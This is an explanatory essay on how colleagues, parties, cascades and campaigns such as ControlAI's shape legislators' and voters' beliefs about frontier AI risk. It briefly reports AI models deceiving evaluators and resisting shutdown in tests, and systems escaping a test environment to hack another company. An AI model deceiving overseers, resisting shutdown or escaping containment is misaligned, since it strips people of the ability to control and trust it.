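# How other people shape what legislators and voters believe about frontier AI risk

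## Beliefs about AI risk and the ways other people affect them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the possibility that such systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The two main ways this might happen are that people lose control of a system that pursues goals nobody gave it, or that they misuse a system that follows their instructions, for instance to make a biological weapon. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

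Legislators have to decide what to do about frontier AI risk, and voters choose the legislators. Most people in either group cannot check the technical evidence themselves, so they rely on colleagues, party leaders, friends and reporters. Psychologists and political scientists study how much other people shape what someone believes, but few experiments have tested this on AI. Most of the research concerns older subjects, such as how legislators vote, how bystanders behave in emergencies and what people think about climate change.

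The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, sets out both sides of the ongoing dispute over AI risk before polling voters on them. Opponents of early rules argue that regulation would sacrifice AI's economic gains and give China a strategic advantage. Supporters answer that frontier models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that the capabilities now speeding up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

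### Five questions that sound alike

Someone who "believes in AI risk" may think a catastrophe is possible, or may also assign it a probability. Worrying about it, wanting the government to regulate AI, and voting on the issue are each separate matters. Voting on it depends on salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a person's attention or vote, as distinct from what the person believes about it. Polls and news reports routinely conflate these five things.

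Ruth Keller is an invented member of the US House of Representatives who represents a farming district. She says AI could wipe out humanity, meaning that she can't rule it out, and when pressed for a number she puts the chance at 2 percent this century. That level of risk would be unacceptable for an airline, but she doesn't worry much about it because she is preoccupied with her district's hospital, which is about to close. She also opposes government licensing of AI developers, since she expects the largest companies to write the rules and Chinese companies to ignore them. She still votes for a licensing bill, because a data center has raised electricity bills in her district and the sponsor has added a clause to cap them.

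A reporter who heard the first answer could write that Keller fears extinction. One who heard her discuss licensing could call her a skeptic, and one who saw only the vote could report that she had changed her mind. Other people can also change one of the five without changing the rest. For example, a colleague's speech might frighten her without changing the 2 percent.

Real polls show the same gaps. The Argument, a US magazine, found that a quarter of voters think humanity could go extinct but do not rank AI as an important issue; just 6 percent put it among their top two. The probability people assign to the risk is harder to measure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. One respondent could take "moderate" to mean one in a hundred and another could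 take it to mean one in three, so the figure doesn't show how probable they think the outcome is.

At least some people who want guardrails on AI are not worried that it threatens human survival. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while 91 percent thought it important that the United States set guardrails. Respondents also differed on how much to restrict development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

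The gap is wider when the question is about AI in general. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39 percent expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative. So at least 29 percent of the public wanted more regulation without expecting AI to be harmful overall. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey from August 2026, also found more support for regulation than worry, with half of Americans worried about AI and 59 percent in favor of strict regulation.

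These attitudes also change separately. The Annenberg researchers had asked mostly the same people the same questions four months earlier. Over those months, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, while expectations about AI's effect on the country became only slightly more optimistic. The rise in opposition to data centers therefore wasn't a sign of growing dread about AI.

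*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centers helped shape key races in November 2026. In a sense, then, some people did vote on AI, but that doesn't mean they voted on extinction. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. Twenty-nine percent gave an economic answer, and AI did not reach the 4 percent needed to appear in the published list. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

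### How other people come into it

Psychologists have long distinguished between normative and informational reasons for going along with others. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard defined informational influence as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality." For example, a senator hears from a colleague on the intelligence committee that a new model lied to its testers, takes this as evidence, and raises her own estimate of the danger.

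Normative influence is a change in what a person says or does to fit in or avoid a penalty, whether or not the person's belief changes. For example, a congressman who privately thinks extinction from AI is a real possibility might laugh along when his colleagues call it science fiction. Deutsch and Gerard noted that it is possible to "say things which one disbelieves" to match the views of others. *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter, explains that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a lasting change of opinion. The congressman, by contrast, may stop pretending to agree once he leaves the room.

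Deutsch and Gerard also showed how an experiment can begin to separate normative from informational influence. They asked 101 college students to say which of three lines matched a given line. The task was easy, but each student first heard answers from stooges posing as participants, who all gave the same wrong answer on most trials. Students who sat face to face with the stooges copied an average of 7.1 of these errors, while students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button copied 5.9. This difference suggests normative influence. The errors that students copied even behind partitions may be partly due to informational influence, though Deutsch and Gerard found afterwards that many of these students hadn't realized their answers were anonymous. Belonging to a team had a much larger effect than being visible. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most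 accurate groups, students behind partitions copied an average of 12.5 errors, even though copying made their group less likely to win.

In another variation, some of the face-to-face students wrote down their own answer before hearing anyone else's, on a sheet that nobody was going to collect. Their copied errors fell from 7.1 to 1.7. Judging lines on a card is very different from judging a risk to humanity's future, but if something similar happens in a legislature, it matters a good deal whether members work out a view of AI risk before or after they learn what their colleagues think.

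A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about which position supporters should take. For example, a voter who has never thought about licensing AI developers might hear his party's leader call it a gift to China and oppose it from then on. The cue may work as information, if he trusts the leader's judgment, or as pressure, if he doesn't want to disagree with his friends. Party cues on AI still seemed weak in the summer of 2026. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 21 to 33 percent on the eleven other issues they asked about.

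A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. A legislator who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet because she assumes her constituents would find the subject ridiculous. If she is wrong about them, her silence may mislead other legislators too. Polls can measure such beliefs. In the spring, pollsters for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living came up in 93 percent of answers, and AI or data centers in 6 percent. That was a fairly good guess about voters' priorities, but voters can worry about AI without ranking it among their top issues. A staffer who concluded that voters aren't worried about AI would be wrong, according to Quinnipiac's numbers.

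### Why legislators are in a different position

Legislators have to take positions on farm subsidies, military bases, hospital funding and many other subjects, and they cannot become experts on most of them. Their staffs are small. A British member of Parliament may have two to five people, who also deal with constituents' problems, and none of them has a free week to read technical papers on AI evaluation. Legislators therefore sensibly ask a trusted colleague who has followed the subject. This makes them unusually open to informational influence, at least on topics where they don't already hold a firm view.

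Legislators are also open to pressure. Party leaders in Congress help decide who sits on which committee and which bills reach a vote, so a member who crosses them over AI may be punished on an issue she cares about more. An opponent or a super PAC can also put a remark she makes about human extinction into an advertisement. A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Pro-AI super PACs spent heavily in 2026 and, by Chow's account, struggled to turn the money into victories. But a member deciding that spring whether to give a speech did not know how the November elections would turn out, and the prospect of punishment can be enough to keep her quiet.

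Voters who answer a pollster face almost none of this pressure, since nobody will run an advertisement against them. They also have less reason to look into the subject, because a single vote almost never decides anything, so they may give an answer they have barely thought about. Polls therefore supply plenty of private answers from voters, but many are shallow. The evidence on legislators is mostly speeches, signatures and votes, which are considered but public, so they are a poor guide to what legislators privately think.

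### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

If two members of the House are friends and one calls for limits on superintelligence a month after the other, the first may have persuaded the second, but nobody can tell from the sequence alone. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) explains why, using the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared taste for thrills, or because both are on a bridge that is collapsing.

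The shared taste is a case of homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate, which can look much like influence. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all legislators are cautious by temperament, half are easygoing, and members make friends only with their own kind. Each month, a cautious member has a 60 percent chance of speaking publicly about AI risk and an easygoing member has a 10 percent chance, and no member influences another. If a member's friend spoke last month, the friend is probably cautious, so the member probably is too, and the member's chance of speaking this month is 53 percent. If the friend stayed silent, the chance is 25 percent. A researcher who saw only the speeches and friendships would find that members were about twice as likely to speak after a friend had spoken, even though no one had influenced anyone.

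Knowing that the friend spoke first doesn't help, since in this example the friend always does. Comparing members with similar recorded characteristics doesn't reliably help either. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study of how an online service spread among users of a messaging program. The researchers matched people on 46 recorded characteristics, but a trait missing from the list could still have shaped both who befriended whom and who signed up. To rule this out, researchers have to measure every trait that affects the behavior, or every trait that affects the friendships, or else make strong assumptions about both.

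Shared news can change people's beliefs at the same time even if they don't influence each other. Quinnipiac conducted a poll in September 2026, just after public warnings about rogue AI agents. Two legislators who became alarmed that month may have influenced each other, or they may have read the same warnings.

Random assignment deals with much of this. A researcher randomly picks half of 2,000 voters to read that their own representative is worried about AI. The two halves will be alike on average in temperament, party, news habits and even traits nobody thought to measure. If the half that read the statement ends up more worried, by more than chance would produce, the statement caused the difference. This is much harder to do with legislators, because researchers can't randomly assign their friends, though they can randomize what legislators receive in the mail.

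Even a clean experiment shows only that one message had an effect in one setting. It doesn't show whether people were persuaded or merely wanted to fit in. Comparing private answers with public ones, as Deutsch and Gerard did, helps distinguish the two. The researcher also has to choose which of the five things to measure, because a message that raises worry may not change votes.

### Four explanations

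There are four competing explanations of how legislators and voters form their views of frontier AI risk. The first is that concern spreads when people voice it, because each person who speaks up gives others a reason to take the danger seriously and makes it safer for them to say so. The second is that other people's calm has the most influence, because people who see alarming evidence but nobody else reacting conclude that it can't be so bad. The third is that party loyalty and dislike of regulation determine people's views, so they accept or reject a warning depending on who gives it and what remedy that person proposes. The fourth is that people respond to the evidence itself, and that what looks like influence is mostly many people hearing the same arguments and living through the same events.

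## The view that concern spreads once enough people voice it

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has built its work with legislators around the first of these explanations. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, describes a bet that the danger has to become common knowledge before anyone can deal with it.

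Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Private briefings can't create it by themselves. Fifty members of Parliament could each leave a briefing alarmed and assume that the other forty-nine were unconcerned. ControlAI therefore asks the people it briefs to support a public statement, so that their colleagues can see who is concerned.

According to García Martínez, early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance, and later ones found it easier because trusted colleagues had already taken one. A signature would then influence people in both of the ways that Deutsch and Gerard distinguished, by giving evidence that someone sensible has looked into the danger and by making ridicule less likely for the next person who signs. Once there are enough supporters, they start to recruit others, and campaigners no longer have to win over each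 person from scratch. If this is right, a legislature in which nobody mentions extinction may still have many members who would mention it if colleagues they trust did so first.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter put a similar idea into mathematical form in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot, with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

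If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

Such a process stops when the count of people whose threshold is *n* or lower equals *n*, the number who have already acted. If the count is higher than *n*, someone else will join. In the first crowd the count is *n* + 1 until everyone has joined, so the riot spreads to the whole crowd. In the second crowd only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, so the riot stops at one person.

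A single campaigner could change that result by persuading any one bystander in the second crowd to join regardless of what others do. Two people would then be acting, which is enough for anyone with a threshold of 2, and the rest of the square would follow in turn. ControlAI's early briefings might have filled gaps of this kind. The people who join later don't need to change their minds about the danger. Ruth Keller, the invented representative from the farming district, might refuse to be the first in her party to sign a statement about extinction but be happy to be the thirtieth, while still putting the chance of it at 2 percent.

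In Granovetter's square everyone can see everyone else, but legislators pay most attention to a smaller circle. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that this matters when an act is risky, controversial or requires sacrifice. News can spread through a single acquaintance, but people usually want to see several of their own contacts do such an act before they do it themselves. Centola and Macy called this pattern complex contagion.

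Centola tested part of this view in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), which randomly placed 1,528 people in online networks and told them when their contacts joined a health forum. In some networks a person's contacts were mostly connected to one another, and in others they were scattered at random. About 54 percent of people joined in the close-knit networks and 38 percent in the random ones, even though news can cross a random network in fewer steps. People in the close-knit networks were more likely to hear that a second and third contact had joined, which made them more likely to join. Telling voters that AI might kill them is much riskier for a politician than joining a health forum, so hearing from several contacts may matter even more, but Centola didn't test that.

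### The British campaign

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff.

ControlAI's statement opens with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Its supporters affirm that specialized AI is good for growth, innovation and public services, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. When ControlAI first showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, they all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians eventually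 signed it.

The warning was wrong, then, but the wording may have helped. The sentence about extinction is a report of what experts have said, so a politician can agree that they said it while doubting that it is true. Supporters ask the government only for regulation, which many people want for other reasons. A signature therefore shows that someone is willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction", but not how likely they think extinction is or how much they worry about it.

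The fullest figures come from a comparison of campaigns written by lgonza, a member of a group called Torchbearer Community, and a co-author. By May 5, 2026, which was 16 months into the campaign by their count, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members did this work.

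About 48.5 percent of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. That is a lot for a cold approach, but the figure excludes politicians who ignored the invitation, and those who agreed to a meeting about superintelligence were probably more open to the subject. We therefore can't infer from it how the rest of Parliament would respond.

The same figures are weak evidence that support also spread outside the meetings. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different non-supporter, a 48.5 percent rate would account for only about 80 signatures, leaving around 45 people who signed without a meeting or before theirs began. lgonza and the co-author attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. The others may have heard about the statement from colleagues, as García Martínez says began to happen, or simply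 answered an email from ControlAI.

A colleague's introduction can also help by securing a meeting, even if it does little to change beliefs itself. Suppose an MP who has signed persuades a friend to give ControlAI half an hour, and the friend signs afterwards. The evidence in the briefing may have been enough to convince the friend, who might have signed a year earlier if anyone had gotten through to the office.

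### Debates, an amendment and a bill

On January 8, 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI under control and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt also thanked ControlAI for its help when he asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). The minister turned him down, arguing that Britain would be safest if it became a leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

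In the second debate, Baroness Foster said that holding two within a month was a telling sign of growing concern (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). But the two debates weren't independent signs of concern. Seven of the first nine speakers on January 8, including Foster, are listed as supporters on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, as is Hunt. If other peers reasoned as Foster did, a fairly small group could have made the whole House seem more worried than it was. Creating that impression would still be social influence, and it might well spread concern.

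When the speakers on January 8 explained why they were worried, they mostly cited people outside Parliament, such as the head of MI5, Nobel laureates and AI executives. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried," said Baroness Cass. Lord Goldsmith did appeal to colleagues, urging the government to join the parliamentarians, many of them in the room, who had called for a prohibition. The speeches may understate how much colleagues influence each other, though, because people may not notice that influence and an MI5 warning is more respectable to quote than a private conversation.

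In March a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, known as NC12, would allow a minister to order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it. In a later PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel encouraged the Lords to take the idea forward in the autumn.

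Sobel then introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can get around or disable the human authorities meant to control them. It would also restrict work leading up to such systems, create criminal offenses punishable by fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban.

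Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their request was much bolder than the original statement, which asks only for regulation. At least four of the five signatories Stan names had already supported that statement, so the letter doesn't necessarily show that new people had joined.

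The government declined to back Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for November 13, but it isn't among the 22 bills from individual MPs on the Commons agenda for that day (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026).

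The subject still reached the main Commons chamber. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and another supporter of the statement, was due to lead the chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI on November 19, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Eleven days later, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans had to stay in control of AI, and proposed that independent experts check how developers manage the risks. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he gives more weight to experts than to backbenchers, attributing the move to conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and to the government's AI Security Institute, which had just written to warn that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

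ControlAI is trying the same approach elsewhere. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. The group also briefs legislators in Germany.

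### Did support speed up?

García Martínez describes three stages. The first ten or so supporters were slow and difficult to find. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, at about the same rate as the briefings. After that, existing supporters began making introductions, meetings became easier to get, and by February 2026 the message was spreading "faster and faster."

The published totals don't show this continuing. ControlAI had passed 100 supporters by December 2025, or roughly eight a month if the campaign began in December 2024, as lgonza and the co-author report. It added at most 25 more by May 2026, or about five a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the figure at "more than 125" on July 30, and ControlAI's website gave the same rounded number in August.

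Support may have grown in a burst in the middle of 2025 that these few totals are too coarse to show. If the first ten supporters took months to find, later ones must have come faster than the average. The apparent standstill in the summer of 2026 could also be partly an illusion, because ControlAI may not have updated a rounded number, and by then it was putting its effort into a ban. Still, if each new supporter made the next one easier to win, support should have grown fastest after the hundredth, but it seems to have grown more slowly than in the year before.

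The briefings didn't speed up much either. García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025 and 140 by February 2026, a rate of eight or nine a month in both periods. This may only mean that one person can't fit in more.

A slowdown doesn't refute Granovetter's model, which is compatible with almost any curve. If each person in the square takes a minute to react, thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on add one rioter a minute, so the total rises in a straight line. A sudden surge requires many people with similar thresholds, such as 40 MPs who are each waiting for about 50 others to sign. A standstill at 125 signatures would mean that everyone left has a threshold above 125. Thresholds chosen afterwards can explain all three outcomes, so the model is testable only if someone measures them in advance, for instance by asking MPs privately how many colleagues would have to sign before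 they did.

### Comparing it with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. They are open about their conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, the group to which both authors belong, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. They also chose the eight campaigns. Their figures allow a rough check on the conclusion, because some of the other campaigns recruited only MPs, while half of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster are peers, who don't have voters to answer to.

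| Campaign | Supporters counted | Period | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

Among MPs alone, ControlAI's campaign was about as fast as Zero Hour's and much slower than the other two. If it began in September 2024, as García Martínez reports, it was even slower.

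ControlAI's campaign deserves some leniency, however, because its task was harder. Supporters of the Big Ask only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, and the People's Pledge took up a cause that 61 percent of the public already backed. ControlAI asked politicians to sign something that most of them had never heard of. According to the comparison, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US representative Ted Lieu, had previously signed a statement on extinction from AI. It is impressive that three people got this far, but they could have done it by giving good briefings, without supporters influencing one another.

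### What else could explain it

The list of supporters has a pattern that Centola would expect. It includes all four Plaid Cymru MPs and all four Greens elected in 2024, compared with about 25 of Labour's roughly 400 MPs. Members of a four-person party see one another constantly, so each would soon have had several close colleagues who had signed. But people who join the same small party also tend to think alike, like the friends in Shalizi and Thomas's example who share a taste for thrills. These MPs also have no government jobs to lose by signing, and a party of four can agree on a common position at a meeting.

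ControlAI's staff were also getting better at their work. García Martínez recalls repeatedly refining the explanation while looking for the first supporters, and a better pitch would have won people over more quickly even if no MPs spoke to each other. Constituents also added pressure. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, with most of the growth in the second half of 2025, which may be about when sign-ups supposedly took off. Other campaigners were active too. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a separate group (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025).

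García Martínez acknowledges that sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development also made parliamentarians more interested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. Sobel began the argument for a ban with that incident.

ControlAI could separate some of these causes. It knows when it approached each politician, who introduced them, and whether and when they signed. If colleagues' support matters, the share of politicians who sign after a briefing should have risen once the list was long, particularly among those with several close colleagues on it. A better test would be for staff to toss a coin before each briefing and mention the existing supporters only on heads. A clearly higher signing rate after heads would suggest that hearing about colleagues' support makes politicians more likely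 to sign.

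## The view that people discount alarming evidence when others stay calm

Most members of Parliament never signed ControlAI's statement, so an MP who had just read something frightening about AI would have seen far more calm colleagues than worried ones. On this view, the calm would have the stronger effect.

### The smoke-filled room

The best-known evidence for this view is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room, and a few minutes later they let in white smoke through a wall vent. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke thickened, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. They gave each student up to six minutes to report the smoke.

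Seventy-five percent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke. Only 10 percent did so when they sat with two stooges who noticed the smoke and carried on writing. In a third version, three real participants sat together, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

Someone reported the smoke in 38 percent of the groups of three. If each person had a 75 percent chance of reporting it regardless of the others, the figure would have been 98 percent, because any of the three could raise the alarm. The samples were small, with only ten students sitting beside stooges, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

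Latané and Darley then asked the students what they had been thinking. Most of those who had stayed put had decided that there was no fire. Some thought the smoke was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. This suggests informational influence, since the students seem to have changed their minds about what they were looking at. But after sitting in a smoky room coughing for six minutes, they had a motive to invent a harmless explanation, so the interviews don't rule out that they were just afraid of looking foolish.

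### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for decades, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers at the time said AGI was too far away to prepare for, and that people could start once it was clearly getting close. Yudkowsky replied that people would never all agree it was close.

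The argument depends on a difference between fire alarms and smoke. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People still leave when they hear one. Yudkowsky thinks this is because an alarm creates common knowledge, so nobody will look silly for leaving. Smoke doesn't create common knowledge, so each person in a smoky room tries to look calm while checking on the others, who are doing the same. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly think most others do not. ControlAI hopes its public statement will create common knowledge, as an alarm does.

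Yudkowsky expected the signs of approaching AGI to be ambiguous, like smoke, because people can always argue about what an achievement in AI means. Before 1997, some people thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using techniques with little use for anything else, and the main lesson was that chess was easier to automate than people had thought. Skeptics can say the same about any later achievement, and sometimes they will be right.

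The essay includes a test for readers who think AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years but feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, their hesitation had little to do with the uncertainty, because the estimate is still 50 percent.

Yudkowsky's predictions have had mixed results. In the essay, he predicted that heads of major AI research groups would keep writing articles about the folly of fearing the destruction of life on Earth. Several have instead called for reducing the risk of extinction, as ControlAI's statement points out. But people still disagree about what each new sign means. When OpenAI's systems escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026, Alex Sobel took this as a reason for a ban, but the British government did not.

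The claim about fire alarms also needs qualifying. One reader commented on the essay that people leave when an alarm sounds partly because schools have drilled them to since childhood. People also remain influenced by those around them when an alarm sounds. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) tested whether 150 people, one at a time, would leave when a fire alarm went off. People with a companion who stayed put were less likely to leave than people on their own, while a companion who left made people more likely to leave. Other people's behavior can therefore either discourage or encourage a response to an alarm, as the first two explanations of belief about AI risk would predict.

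Yudkowsky thinks the students in the smoky room were embarrassed, but their own accounts suggest they had stopped believing there was a fire. Both could happen in a legislature. Some members might be alarmed by a report on AI but say nothing for fear of ridicule. Others, who aren't embarrassed themselves and are unaware of this fear, might take the silence as a sign that the report is nothing to worry about, and so believe less in the danger.

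### Information cascades

People can also go wrong by copying each other even when nobody is embarrassed and everyone reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a simple model of information cascades. In a cascade, people make the same choice one after another, each setting aside private evidence because of what earlier people did.

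To apply the model to AI, suppose that legislators take turns announcing whether they accept or dismiss a warning about a new system. Before anyone looks into it, the danger is equally likely to be real or not. Each legislator receives some private evidence, perhaps from a conversation with an engineer, which points in the right direction with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half and the same for everyone. Legislators can see what earlier colleagues announced but not the evidence behind it, and they care only about being right.

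The first legislator has only her own evidence, so she follows it. If she dismisses the warning, the second legislator can tell that her evidence was reassuring. If his own evidence is also reassuring, he dismisses the warning too. If it is alarming, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two legislators have dismissed the warning, and the third legislator's evidence is alarming. She knows the first had reassuring evidence. The second either had reassuring evidence too, or had alarming evidence and chose by coin flip. If there is no danger, the chance of two dismissals is *p* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)/2], which equals *p*(1 + *p*)/2. If the danger is real, the chance is (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/2], or (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Her own alarming evidence is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the danger is real. Together, these give odds of (1 + *p*) to (2 − *p*)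 that there is no danger.

Those odds favor "no danger" whenever *p* is more than one half. If *p* is 0.7, they are 1.7 to 1.3, so the third legislator should think there is a 57 percent chance that the warning is false, despite her own evidence, and she dismisses it. The fourth legislator realizes that she would have done so whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in and dismisses the warning too, as does everyone after him. A hundred legislators in a row could dismiss the warning even if 98 of them had alarming evidence.

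The chance of this kind of mistake is easy to work out. Suppose the danger is real and *p* is 0.7. The first two legislators can receive four combinations of evidence:

| First legislator's evidence | Second legislator's evidence | Chance | Both accept the warning | Both dismiss it | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Alarming | 49% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Alarming | Reassuring | 21% | 10.5% | 0 | 10.5% |
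| Reassuring | Alarming | 21% | 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Reassuring | Reassuring | 9% | 0 | 9% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |

If the first two legislators split, their choices cancel out and the third decides as if she were the first. This continues until a pair agrees. Each pair has a 79 percent chance of agreeing, including a 19.5 percent chance of agreeing on the wrong answer, so the chance that the process ends in the wrong answer is 19.5 divided by 79, or about 25 percent.

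A single legislator relying on her own evidence would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so a chamber of hundreds does barely better than one person. If 101 legislators each wrote down the answer their own evidence suggested, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The legislators in this example have plenty of evidence between them, but they never share most of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people can do better if some of them choose before seeing what the others chose. Similarly, Deutsch and Gerard's students copied far fewer errors after writing down their own answers.

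An expert can make the problem worse. Suppose the chair of a technology committee speaks first and everyone knows that her evidence is right 71 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for everyone else. The second legislator should copy her even if his evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The whole chamber then relies on one person, who is wrong 29 percent of the time. If she were right 69 percent of the time, the second legislator would follow his own evidence, and later members could learn from both.

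Cascades are fragile, however, because they depend on little evidence. Suppose a thousand legislators have dismissed the warning and then someone publishes a report that supports it. The last 998 dismissals add no evidence to the first two. The next legislator with alarming evidence should now accept the warning, even if such reports are right only 60 percent of the time, because the first two dismissals no longer outweigh the report and her own evidence combined.

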